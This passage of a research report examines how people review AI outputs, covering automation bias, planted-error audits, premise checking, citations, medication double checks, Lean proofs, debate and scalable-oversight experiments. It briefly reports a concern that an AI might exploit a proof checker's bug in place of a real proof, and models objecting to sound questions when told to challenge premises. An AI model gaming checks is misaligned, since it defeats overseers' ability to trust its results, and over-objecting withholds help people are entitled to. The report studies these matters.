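| A scale | 31.8 kg | 477 mg | The AI's dose is 2.2 times as large |

If she uses the record, she takes longer and still misses the error. The procedure may even make her more confident in the wrong dose, because she seems to have reached it independently.

A guess from the child's age would also give the wrong dose, but it could still help her catch the error because it doesn't depend on the record and is close enough to the truth to make 1,050 mg look suspicious. At a clinic with many unusually heavy children, though, the same method would make correct weights look wrong.

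The scale gives her the right dose, but she still has to trust it over the AI's. The heart-sound trial suggests that some people would change their answer to 1,050 mg. A safer rule might require her to weigh the child again whenever the two doses differ by more than, say, 20%, instead of leaving her to decide which to trust.

### Practice with planted errors

Reviewers could also practise on outputs that contain known errors. This should show them what the AI's mistakes look like and, if they learn the correct answers afterwards, how many they miss. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a clinical review, recommends both an independent first assessment and simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice, but tests neither. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers gave pupils fluent but false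 chatbot answers because people need to see such mistakes to learn about them.

Reviewers may not get better at catching errors just by encountering them. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, the AI's accuracy dropped to between 45% and 75% for 72 images in the middle of the task, so it made roughly 29 wrong suggestions. When its accuracy returned to 90%, participants did no better than they had before the drop. In Beck and colleagues' study, people checking emissions figures likewise remained about as trusting after three wrong figures in a row. Practice probably needs to include feedback, so people learn which answers they should have questioned.

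Planted errors can also be used to measure how well reviewers do. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, after some of the ratings had been made wrong on purpose. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Experts often recognised a bad rating without changing their own rating to reflect their doubts, so a system that records only final ratings may miss some of what they notice.

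Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes that organisations plant known errors in ordinary work and measure how many their reviewers catch. With 50 planted errors and a catch rate of 44%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, which is too wide to show whether most training courses have helped. With 400, it shrinks to about five points. Someone must remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before anybody acts on them.

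The kind of planted error determines what the test measures. If a hospital plants only arithmetic errors, it will learn whether its pharmacists catch bad arithmetic. To test whether they catch wrong inputs, it could put wrong weights in the records of simulated patients and see whether anyone asks to have the patients weighed. That would be a fair test only if the pharmacists could have this done.

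### Pay and accountability

Incentives can help people catch some AI errors, but in two experiments people using AI still did worse than people working without it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a recent experiment with an AI that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Paying people for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, compared with 27% among people without AI. Payment also raised the rate at which people admitted they didn't know from 3% to 8%, compared with 44% among people without AI. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, payment combined with feedback helped people reject wrong answers but left them less accurate than people working alone.

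Paying the pharmacist for accuracy won't help her see that the recorded weight is wrong, and it may reward the wrong behaviour if her employer judges accuracy against the same record. An auditor who checks her work against the child's record will count 1,050 mg as correct, and will mark her down if she delays the order to ask about the weight. The effort of objecting also matters. Beck's reviewers flagged fewer figures when they had to type a correction for each one.

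Accountability made no significant difference to the pilots in the early cockpit experiments, although holding reviewers personally responsible should encourage them to check, because they may have to explain themselves later. Responsibility can also discourage disagreement. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who worries about being sued may find it safer to agree with the AI, even when she has doubts.

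A pharmacist who expects to defend her decision might carefully note that she compared the dose with the record. The note would protect her if someone complained, but the child would still get the wrong dose. Schlicker and colleagues suggest sharing accountability with hospitals and developers, who can look for patterns across many cases. For example, a hospital might notice that one clinic records far more heavy children than the others, which no pharmacist could see from a single order.

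### Time to check

Reviewers also need time to act on a warning or a doubt. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published studies, lists time pressure among the conditions that can make clinicians accept wrong suggestions. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments and concluded that people become less complacent about an AI's mistakes when they put more effort into verification. Deadlines had less consistent effects in the pathology and puzzle experiments described earlier.

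More time doesn't necessarily make people more discerning. In Puppart and Aru's study, students who took longer accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more right ones. This is only a correlation, and students may have taken longer because they were already doubtful. Duke Health's *Comment* says clinicians overseeing medical AI need time, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene.

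How reviewers use extra time matters at least as much as how much they get. Suppose a hospital has one extra minute for each of 1,000 orders, 20 of which rely on a wrong weight. If pharmacists use that minute to reread the record, they will probably find very few of the 20. If the hospital instead uses the 1,000 minutes to reweigh 200 randomly chosen children, at five minutes each, it will find about four of the wrong weights.

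## Does listing the premises and checking them at the source work?

Warnings and incentives are meant to change how a reviewer treats the AI's output, but they leave the output unchanged. An organisation can also change what she has to work with, by giving her a list of the output's premises, a link to each source, a colleague's separate check, or a proof that a computer has already verified. Most of these make checking easier, but she is still testing the output against a source and assuming that the source is right.

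### How PremiseCheck works

In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a system to find factual errors in peer reviews. One reviewer objected that a method's creators had tested it only on Gopher, a language model that outsiders couldn't use, but the reviewed paper also reported results with a publicly available model.

The system handles each comment in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5.5, rewrites the comment as one to six premises, each a sentence that is either true or false. It sees the comment but not the paper. It has to include what the comment presupposes, so the question "Did the authors test other models?" becomes the premise that the paper does not test them.
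2. A second model, Jev, separates premises that the paper can settle from those that depend on general knowledge, such as whether a method is a standard point of comparison. Jev writes no text. It only estimates the probability that a statement is true, which makes it very cheap to run.
3. Jev reads the paper and gives each premise a probability.
4. The lowest of these probabilities becomes the comment's score. A low score means that the comment probably contains an error.

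Most of the savings come from not sending the paper to the expensive model. In the largest part of the test, the average comment was only 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), but GPT-5.5 had to process nearly 10,000 tokens to judge a comment alongside its paper.

Suppose a comment has three premises, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.04 of being true. Their average is 0.63, which would make the comment look fairly safe, but their minimum is 0.04, which flags it. Using the minimum is the right rule for finding factual errors because two true premises don't make up for a false one. The probability that all the premises are true also can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one.

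However, the minimum is only an upper limit on the probability that all the premises are true. Three independent premises with a probability of 0.9 each will all be true only about 73% of the time, but the comment would still score 0.9. The rule is good for finding one bad premise, but it doesn't account for small doubts adding up. It would also be too strict for an argument that gives several separate reasons for its conclusion, since the conclusion could still hold if one of them failed.

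Song and colleagues compared the two rules on reviews of machine learning papers. Taking the minimum scored 61.8 and taking the average scored 59.4, on a scale where 50 is chance. When they also counted errors of judgement, such as making too much of a minor flaw, taking the average did slightly better.

The minimum rule also depends on a checker that rarely rejects true premises, because one mistaken rejection is enough to reject the whole comment. When Song and colleagues replaced Jev with an older fact-checking model, the share of premises given a probability below 0.3 rose from 11.2% to 25.5% (leaving out premises about something missing from the paper). Nearly all the comments were correct, so most of these low scores were probably mistakes. At these rates, if a comment has three premises and the mistakes are independent, Jev would flag about 30% of sound comments and the older model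 about 59%.

### How many errors it finds

Song and colleagues tested the system on 9,267 comments that experts had already assessed. The table gives the percent chance that a randomly chosen wrong comment gets a lower score than a randomly chosen correct one.

| Field | PremiseCheck | GPT-5.5 reading the whole paper | Cost of PremiseCheck relative to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language technology | 63.0 | 63.2 | 51% |
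| Machine learning | 68.7 | 66.9 | 47% |
| Natural sciences | 67.5 | 67.8 | 47% |

PremiseCheck therefore matched a model that was near the frontier earlier this year, at about half the cost. The match is well established only in language technology, which had 308 wrong comments. The other two fields had 46 and 65, too few to rule out a difference of several points either way.

The experiment gives fairly strong evidence for listing premises, though neither system was very good at the task. Jev scored 49.9, no better than chance, when it judged whole comments in language technology, but it did as well as GPT-5.5 when given the premises one by one. In a separate test on premises that people had written out, Jev scored 83.8 and GPT-5.5 81.2. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because they are for single premises rather than whole comments, but a clearly stated premise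 seems much easier to check than a paragraph with several half-stated ones.

Listing the premises can also introduce mistakes. Three annotators traced 164 of the system's failures to the step that caused them. Of the 85 false alarms, 40 occurred when GPT-5.5 wrote the premises, most often because it added a claim that the reviewer had not made. The same step caused 19 of the 79 missed errors because GPT-5.5 left out the false claim or weakened it, so a person who checked only the list would miss those errors too.

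Song and colleagues propose that the system flag a few comments for a person to check and show the premise that looks false in each. They simulated this but did not test whether the flags helped people catch more errors. In the simulation on language technology, the most suspicious 5% of comments contained errors two to three times as often as comments picked at random. The flags would therefore cover roughly 30 to 45 of the 308 errors, along with more than 270 sound comments. Because most flagged comments would be sound, an editor who checked them all would have little reason to trust the flags and might soon stop checking.

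In this task, a comment counts as wrong if it misdescribes the paper, so the paper is always the right source to check against, even if its results are false. In most review work, the source also has to be true, as when a pharmacist checks a weight against a record.

### Links that people see and links that they open

A simpler way to help a reviewer check premises is to link each claim to its source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both links and explanations. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI system suggested an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

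| Shown with the answer | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Links improved both rates, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations lowered both rates, meaning people accepted more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. The catch rates are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong.

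Adding an explanation to the links lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong and raised it by 6.5 points when the AI was right. By the same reasoning as for the melanoma rationales, the explanation would raise average accuracy if the AI was wrong less than about 43% of the time. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid missing errors might still prefer links alone.

In Kim and colleagues' study, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link caught the error 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who saw links but didn't open them. The people who opened links may have been more careful or doubtful to begin with, so opening the links may have helped less than this gap suggests.

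People accepted 63% of the wrong answers even after opening a link, although the linked pages were real, relevant and generally accurate. When a link leads to a long page, the reader still has to find the right sentence and notice that it conflicts with the answer. A smaller study by the same researchers also suggests that experiments can exaggerate how often people check. Participants who thought aloud while a researcher watched opened sources in 63.8% of cases, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

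Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the question about Brazil but gave its population as 213 million out of about 430 million, which is roughly half. People caught 30.3% of the wrong answers with an inconsistent explanation and 16.7% of those with a consistent one. The size of the gap is uncertain because only three of the 12 wrong explanations were inconsistent, and they dealt with different questions from the rest. When a false premise is followed by correct reasoning, there is no such contradiction for readers to notice.

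### Why unopened links still persuade

A link may make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Invalid references, including invented and broken ones, had about the same effect as valid ones.

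References that led nowhere evidently added to people's trust, though they shouldn't have. The experiment doesn't show that links make people believe false statements, because the text of the answers did not change with the references. Li and Aral also measured trust rather than how many errors people caught.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with 303 people who put their own questions to a chatbot. Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without, even when the researchers took the citations at random from other people's questions. Unlike Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues found that people trusted random citations less than relevant ones, so readers sometimes notice a bad source. One citation raised trust about as much as five.

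Participants in that experiment checked a citation for only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), even though hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as checking. Those who checked also trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answers.

People check even less in everyday searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written summary led to a click on a source cited in the summary. Many of these visitors probably wanted a quick answer to a trivial question, so the figure is weak evidence about professional reviewers. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), and many said they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other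 online sources. Both results could be right, since people can check without clicking on a citation.

Showing the relevant passage next to the claim would save reviewers from clicking through to the source. Software could also confirm that the quoted passage appears in the source, as it does in some experiments on AI debate. But an accurate quotation from a source that is wrong would only make the mistake look better supported.

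### Double checks of medication

Hospitals have long used a second person to catch errors. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes a procedure in which two nurses verify key details of the patient and the drug before giving the drug. Many hospitals require this for high-risk drugs. The check is independent if the second nurse doesn't know what the first one found, and "primed" if she does and only has to confirm it. The forms that nurses sign may look the same in both cases.

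The evidence that double checks reduce errors is weak. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two people checking and 2.98 with one. The rate was about 29% lower with two people, which is one fewer error for every 1,160 or so doses. If the second check takes two minutes, preventing one error takes about 39 hours of staff time. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically, though preventing a fatal error could justify the 39 hours.

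Another study found no significant difference. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that switched from having two people check several kinds of high-risk medication to having one. Staff reported four errors in seven months of single checks, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. With so few errors, the study could have missed a large effect in either direction. It also counted only errors that staff noticed and reported, and a second checker might raise the count by noticing more of them.

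Reviews of the research reach cautious conclusions, which later papers sometimes report less cautiously. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double checks lower error rates. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites a review by Koyama and colleagues as showing that double checks, as nurses carry them out, are not effective. The second claim is stronger, because insufficient evidence of a benefit doesn't prove that there is none. Both papers note that many studies didn't establish whether nurses had followed the procedure properly, so the results may reflect hurried, primed checks more than independent ones.

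Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague all make proper checks harder. A second signature can also weaken each person's sense of responsibility, since each can assume the other looked carefully. For these reasons, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, recommends using independent double checks selectively. An Italian survey, *Medical error in neonatal units*, found better error detection in units that checked preparation only for high-alert drugs than in units that checked it for every drug. The units with the narrower policy may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the concern that nurses who have to check everything stop checking carefully.

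Even an independent check is unlikely to catch a wrong weight if both people take the weight from the same record, as the two pharmacists did in the earlier example.

In double data entry, two people separately type in the information from the same form, and software flags any differences between their entries. This works well against typing errors, because two people rarely make the same one in the same place. It doesn't catch errors that were already on the form, or errors that both people make by misreading it in the same way.

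### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts also list premises, but they include ones nobody has stated. In a "key assumptions check", a team writes down its main conclusion and then everything that would have to be true for the conclusion to hold. For each assumption, the members ask why they believe it, how sure they are, and what evidence would show it to be false. They then mark the doubtful assumptions for further investigation.

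The sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002 show why listing and checking premises might help. Much of the search focused on a lone gunman in a white van, but the killers were a man and a 17-year-old boy in a blue car. If investigators had written down "one person" and "white van" as assumptions, they might have checked the evidence for each sooner. But an example chosen with hindsight doesn't show how many false assumptions the method usually finds, or how much time teams spend doubting true ones.

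The method is attractive for reviewing AI outputs mainly because it could reveal a missing premise. Under PremiseCheck's instructions, the model must stay close to what the comment asserts or implies. A team that asks "What would have to be true for 477 mg to be safe?" might think of the child's kidneys even if the AI never mentioned them. Park and colleagues found that people were much worse at noticing omissions than false statements, so reviewers most need help with omissions.

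But the team can list only the assumptions its members think of. A list of six may also discourage them from looking for a seventh, much as the radiologists' list of five diagnoses seemed to discourage them from considering others. And someone still has to find out whether each listed assumption is true.

### A proof with 17 million lines

Checking premises and checking reasoning are most completely separated in mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking because there are too many steps for people. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, a small central program, checks every step.

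On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

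1. The statement was right. It came from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had already examined it carefully.
2. The code compiled without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proved that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that contained Mathlib's version.
4. The proof was valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

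People had to understand only a tiny part of all this. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) states in two lines of code that every zero of a certain function, apart from some well-known ones, has a real part of one half. Mathlib already defined that function. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Otherwise, the proof could have assumed its own conclusion as an extra axiom, and every later step would still have been valid.

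The checking itself was quick. One program accepted the full proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a powerful computer, and another took about 28 minutes.

Using several programs to check a proof protects against a bug in any one of them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people worried an AI system might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner wrote one of the programs used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof. A bug in one program is unlikely to be in the rest, so the programs are more independent than two pharmacists using the same record. But they all start from the same statement, and if it had been the wrong one, they could all have accepted a valid proof of it.

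A statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false. The theorem concerns whole numbers greater than zero, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the code also covers 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

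Something close to this happened in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of those, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper presented a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code was a less general result from later in the paper. Someone who knew only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily have believed that the computer had verified the whole paper.

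People can also be left with a lot to check. Xena discusses Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical objects. To be sure that the code states the right theorem, someone would have to read roughly 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them not yet in Mathlib. The post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial definitions carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was easier to certify because other people had already checked its definitions.

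Outside mathematics, this division of labour leaves the reviewer with a harder job. Mathematicians can settle whether a definition is right by reading and discussing it, but a pharmacist can't find out a child's weight that way. Lean could prove that a child who weighs 70 kg should get 1,050 mg at 15 mg per kilogram, and the theorem would be true but wouldn't apply to a child of a different weight.

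### The dose order under each procedure

The table shows each procedure applied to two versions of the dose example. In the first, the record correctly lists 31.8 kg but the AI misreads it as 70 kg. In the second, the record itself lists 70 kg. The times are rough guesses. The cost of the automated check is what Song and colleagues paid per comment on language technology papers.

| Procedure | Catches the AI's misreading? | Catches the wrong record? | Extra cost per order |
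|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check of each premise against the record | Probably | No | About 1 cent |
| Link to the record, not opened | No | No | None |
| Link to the record, opened | Yes, if she compares the weights | No | Up to 1 minute |
| Second pharmacist with the same record | Probably | Only if the weight looks odd | 2 minutes |
| Double entry of the clinic's weight slip | No | Perhaps, if one clerk notices the unit | Under 1 minute |
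| Key assumptions check | Only if someone follows it up | Only if someone follows it up | 5 minutes, plus the follow-up |
| Machine-checked calculation | No | No | Seconds, once someone has written the rule in Lean |
| Weighing the child again | Yes | Yes | 5 minutes |

Several simple procedures catch the misreading, and a hospital could reasonably use the automated check on every order. Only weighing the patient again reliably catches the wrong record. Double entry might prevent the wrong record with little extra work if the slip reads "70 lb" and one of the clerks converts the weight to kilograms. If the slip reads only "70", both clerks will probably type the same number.

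Reweighing every child to find the 20 wrong weights in the earlier example would take about 83 hours for 1,000 orders. Listing the premises can shorten this by showing which fact the dose depends on most and where an error is likely. Entering pounds as kilograms makes a child appear 2.2 times as heavy, so most of these mistakes should be among the children with the highest recorded weights for their age. Suppose 15 of the 20 are among the top 200. Reweighing those 200 would take 1,000 minutes and find 15 wrong weights, compared with about four if the 200 were chosen at random. This method would miss children whose recorded weights were too low, and it would find fewer errors for the same effort in a clinic with many obese patients.

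## Do AI assistants catch what reviewers miss, or share the mistake?

An AI assistant could do much of the checking that people skip. It can read a whole record in seconds and compare every figure with its source, even on the thousandth order. PremiseCheck already does something similar for peer reviews at about a cent per comment.

Suppose the pharmacist's hospital gives her an assistant that checks each dose before she does. If the assistant has only the order and the child's current weight, it will read 70 kg, multiply by 15 and agree with 1,050 mg. If it can also see that the child weighed 29 kg a year ago, it can point out that few children gain 41 kg in a year. Even then, the assistant has to question the recorded weight unprompted, and the pharmacist has to respond well to its warning.

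### Critique models and debates

"Scalable oversight" is the study of methods that help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One early method was to train a model to criticise AI-written work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 OpenAI experiment in which people looked for flaws in summaries. Those who also saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. The critiques pointed out missing information as well as inaccuracies, which is useful because people are bad at noticing omissions.

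OpenAI later trained CriticGPT to find bugs in computer programs. It improved individual people's work, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person and CriticGPT together did no better than CriticGPT alone.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Michael's main result came from people standing in for AI systems, while Khan's came mainly from AI debaters. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges saw which quotations really appeared in it. In both experiments, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who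 argued for a randomly assigned answer.

The verified quotations were a kind of premise check. Suppose a debater quotes a line in which a captain sells his ship. The judge knows the line is real, so she can concentrate on what follows from it. The opponent has a reason to quote a later line in which the captain buys the ship back, so a debate can also expose a premise the first argument left out.

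But both debaters depend on the same text. If two AI systems debated the dose, both could quote "70 kg" from the record, and the software would mark the quotation as genuine.

Recent evidence from human judges is encouraging but limited. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the researchers report as a carried-over benefit, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence of a real gain. When weaker language models acted as judges, results ranged from significant improvements to declines.

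Debate may also help less as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best, but the success rates of all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

### What most oversight tests leave out

In many debate experiments, the single adviser used for comparison argues for the wrong answer half the time. Anyone who always agrees with the adviser will be right half the time, so a debate doesn't have to be very good to do better. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confirmation Bias* that real reviewers often face an AI they know is usually right.

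If an AI is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 90% without catching any errors. If debates bring judges to 80% accuracy, they work better than an adviser who argues for random answers but worse than always agreeing with the AI. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than hearing a frontier model argue for the answer it had chosen. The recent debate trial doesn't fill this gap, because its main comparison is with what the judges believed beforehand.

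Recchia and colleagues used this harder comparison in their experiment. They asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that GPT-4's answers were right most of the time. For each question, they saw its answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received research guidelines that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

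Participants with the guidelines got 73% of the questions right, and those without got 74%. GPT-4 got 75% right, so on average neither group did better than someone who always agreed with it.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after their research. One wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", but that is a poor reason for confidence if the search was unlikely to find contrary evidence. Experts judged that only 39% of the guidelines for the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one. The research was still of some use, since participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

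The same researchers re-examined a well-known 2022 experiment in which people chatting with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants did best when they didn't chat, and their accuracy fell with each extra message. Harder questions may have led to longer chats. Participants may also have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If someone knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of the rest, she would score 79% this way without catching any of the model's mistakes on questions she couldn't answer herself.

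### Two kinds of help for 416 people

Shi and colleagues tested AI help on a much larger scale, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people. The 3,957 items included questions about whether a household robot should refuse an instruction and whether an AI's message was deceptive. Three people judged each item without help, three with one kind of help, and three with another. The researchers treated the most common answer in each group of three as the human answer.

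- **Candidate answers:** Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason. They appeared in random order, with no sign of which one the model preferred.
- **Divided tasks:** Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. The person could edit these and had to answer the rest. The model then asked further questions or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

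To measure how much people could add to an AI, Shi and colleagues define the "opportunity" as the share of all items on which the human answer is right and the AI's is wrong:

opportunity = share of items the AI gets wrong × human accuracy on those items

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items and wrong on 34.7%. People without help were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong, which is 12.7% of all items. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the human answer would therefore score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

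The table compares people with and without help. The opportunities with help follow from the other figures.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Divided tasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Overall accuracy with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
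| Change in accuracy where the AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Opportunity without help | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| Opportunity with help | About 7% | About 8% |

People with help did better where the AI was right and much worse where it was wrong, and these changes nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy could conclude that the divided tasks had made its reviewers slightly better, even though they corrected far fewer of the AI's errors.

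Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison isn't causal. They ran the conditions as separate studies and can't confirm from their records that they assigned people at random. The AI answers in the table also come from separate runs of the models, so people sometimes saw different answers. Still, people's accuracy where the AI was wrong fell by about 15 points with both kinds of help, and randomised experiments have found that wrong advice has similar effects.

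When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people rarely chose the right one. On the deception questions, they did so in only 11% of the cases where they picked one of the candidates. This suggests that the help often failed because people couldn't tell why the right answer was better, even when it was listed.

On a set of cultural questions, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions that the tasks were divided into, so people mostly reviewed its work. One task asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a certain number of years after those of two other Danes. Gemini's own final answer was correct, but people saw only its answers to the smaller questions. The three people who had this help each relied on a different false premise from those answers, such as a birth year for the wrong film-maker, and each named a different wrong director.

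The assistants also had no web search, even on two datasets where the standalone models had it. On one of those, a set of factual questions, people with candidate answers were 26 points less accurate than people without help. But on a small set of fairness questions based on legislation and medical sources, people without help did badly, and both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

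Shi and colleagues found that the mistakes of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, overlapped more with each other than a model's mistakes did with people's. They measured this with a correlation that is 1 if two sources get exactly the same items wrong and 0 if their errors are unrelated. It was 0.60 for the two models and 0.41 for a model and people without help. On most of the datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. An organisation that replaces its reviewers with a second model may therefore catch fewer of the first model's mistakes, even if the second model is better at the task.

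### Whether models question premises

An assistant can't warn a reviewer about a false premise that it has accepted. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on mathematics problems with planted faults. One problem stated that 10% of a library's books were in German, and later stated that 20% were. The table shows how often some of the models pointed out such faults.

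| Model | Without a prompt to check | When told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

These models are now old, but the gap fits a 2026 finding by Chen and colleagues that models let false claims pass inside a work task even though they corrected the same claims in isolation. Telling every assistant to look for false premises could make models object to sound problems. Li and colleagues gave this instruction only with faulty problems, so their test can't show how often that would happen.

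*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that telling a model to challenge false premises can also make it object to many sound questions. Under an ordinary prompt, the model in its main experiment explicitly challenged none of the false premises in a set of questions. When told to challenge them, it objected to 74% of the false premises but also to 57% of the sound questions, in one case wrongly claiming that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguished the two kinds of question, was only about 0.5, so the instruction mostly made it more likely to object to any question. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, objected to sound questions slightly more often than to faulty ones.

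The researchers did better with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal state and flags questions that seem doubtful. When they told the model to challenge only those questions, it objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, raising d′ to about 0.9. The model missed more false premises this way, but its objections were a much better sign that a premise was false.

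Other recent results are also mixed. In *RPCBench* (2026), 11 models detected an average of 52% of the flawed premises in requests for recommendations. When they detected a flaw, they could usually locate it and respond sensibly. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a language model built into a consumer device made up answers to 69% of questions with false premises, compared with about 26% for a similar-sized Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. An organisation therefore can't assume an assistant will question premises because a comparable one does. It should test the assistant on both flawed and sound requests, as *PremiseSQL* (2026) does by pairing each of 1,800 flawed database questions with the original.

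### Code auditors and false assurances

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether AI systems check what other software tells them. They asked models to look for security holes in short pieces of code. Some pieces had a known hole, and others came from after a programmer had repaired it. Alongside the code, the models saw notes from an analysis tool, and the researchers had falsified some of these notes in one of two ways:

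- A false assurance stated that the code contained a safety check when that check was missing.
- A false warning stated that a safety check was missing when the code contained it.

A model could detect either kind of false note, an assurance or a warning, by reading the code. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the holes with true notes but only 64% with false assurances. However, it correctly cleared more of the repaired pieces with false warnings (79%) than with true notes (67%), apparently because a warning made it look for the check and find it.

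Liu and Gao then repeated the test with seven other models. For four of them, false assurances significantly reduced the share of holes found, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False warnings did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model set-ups in the study.

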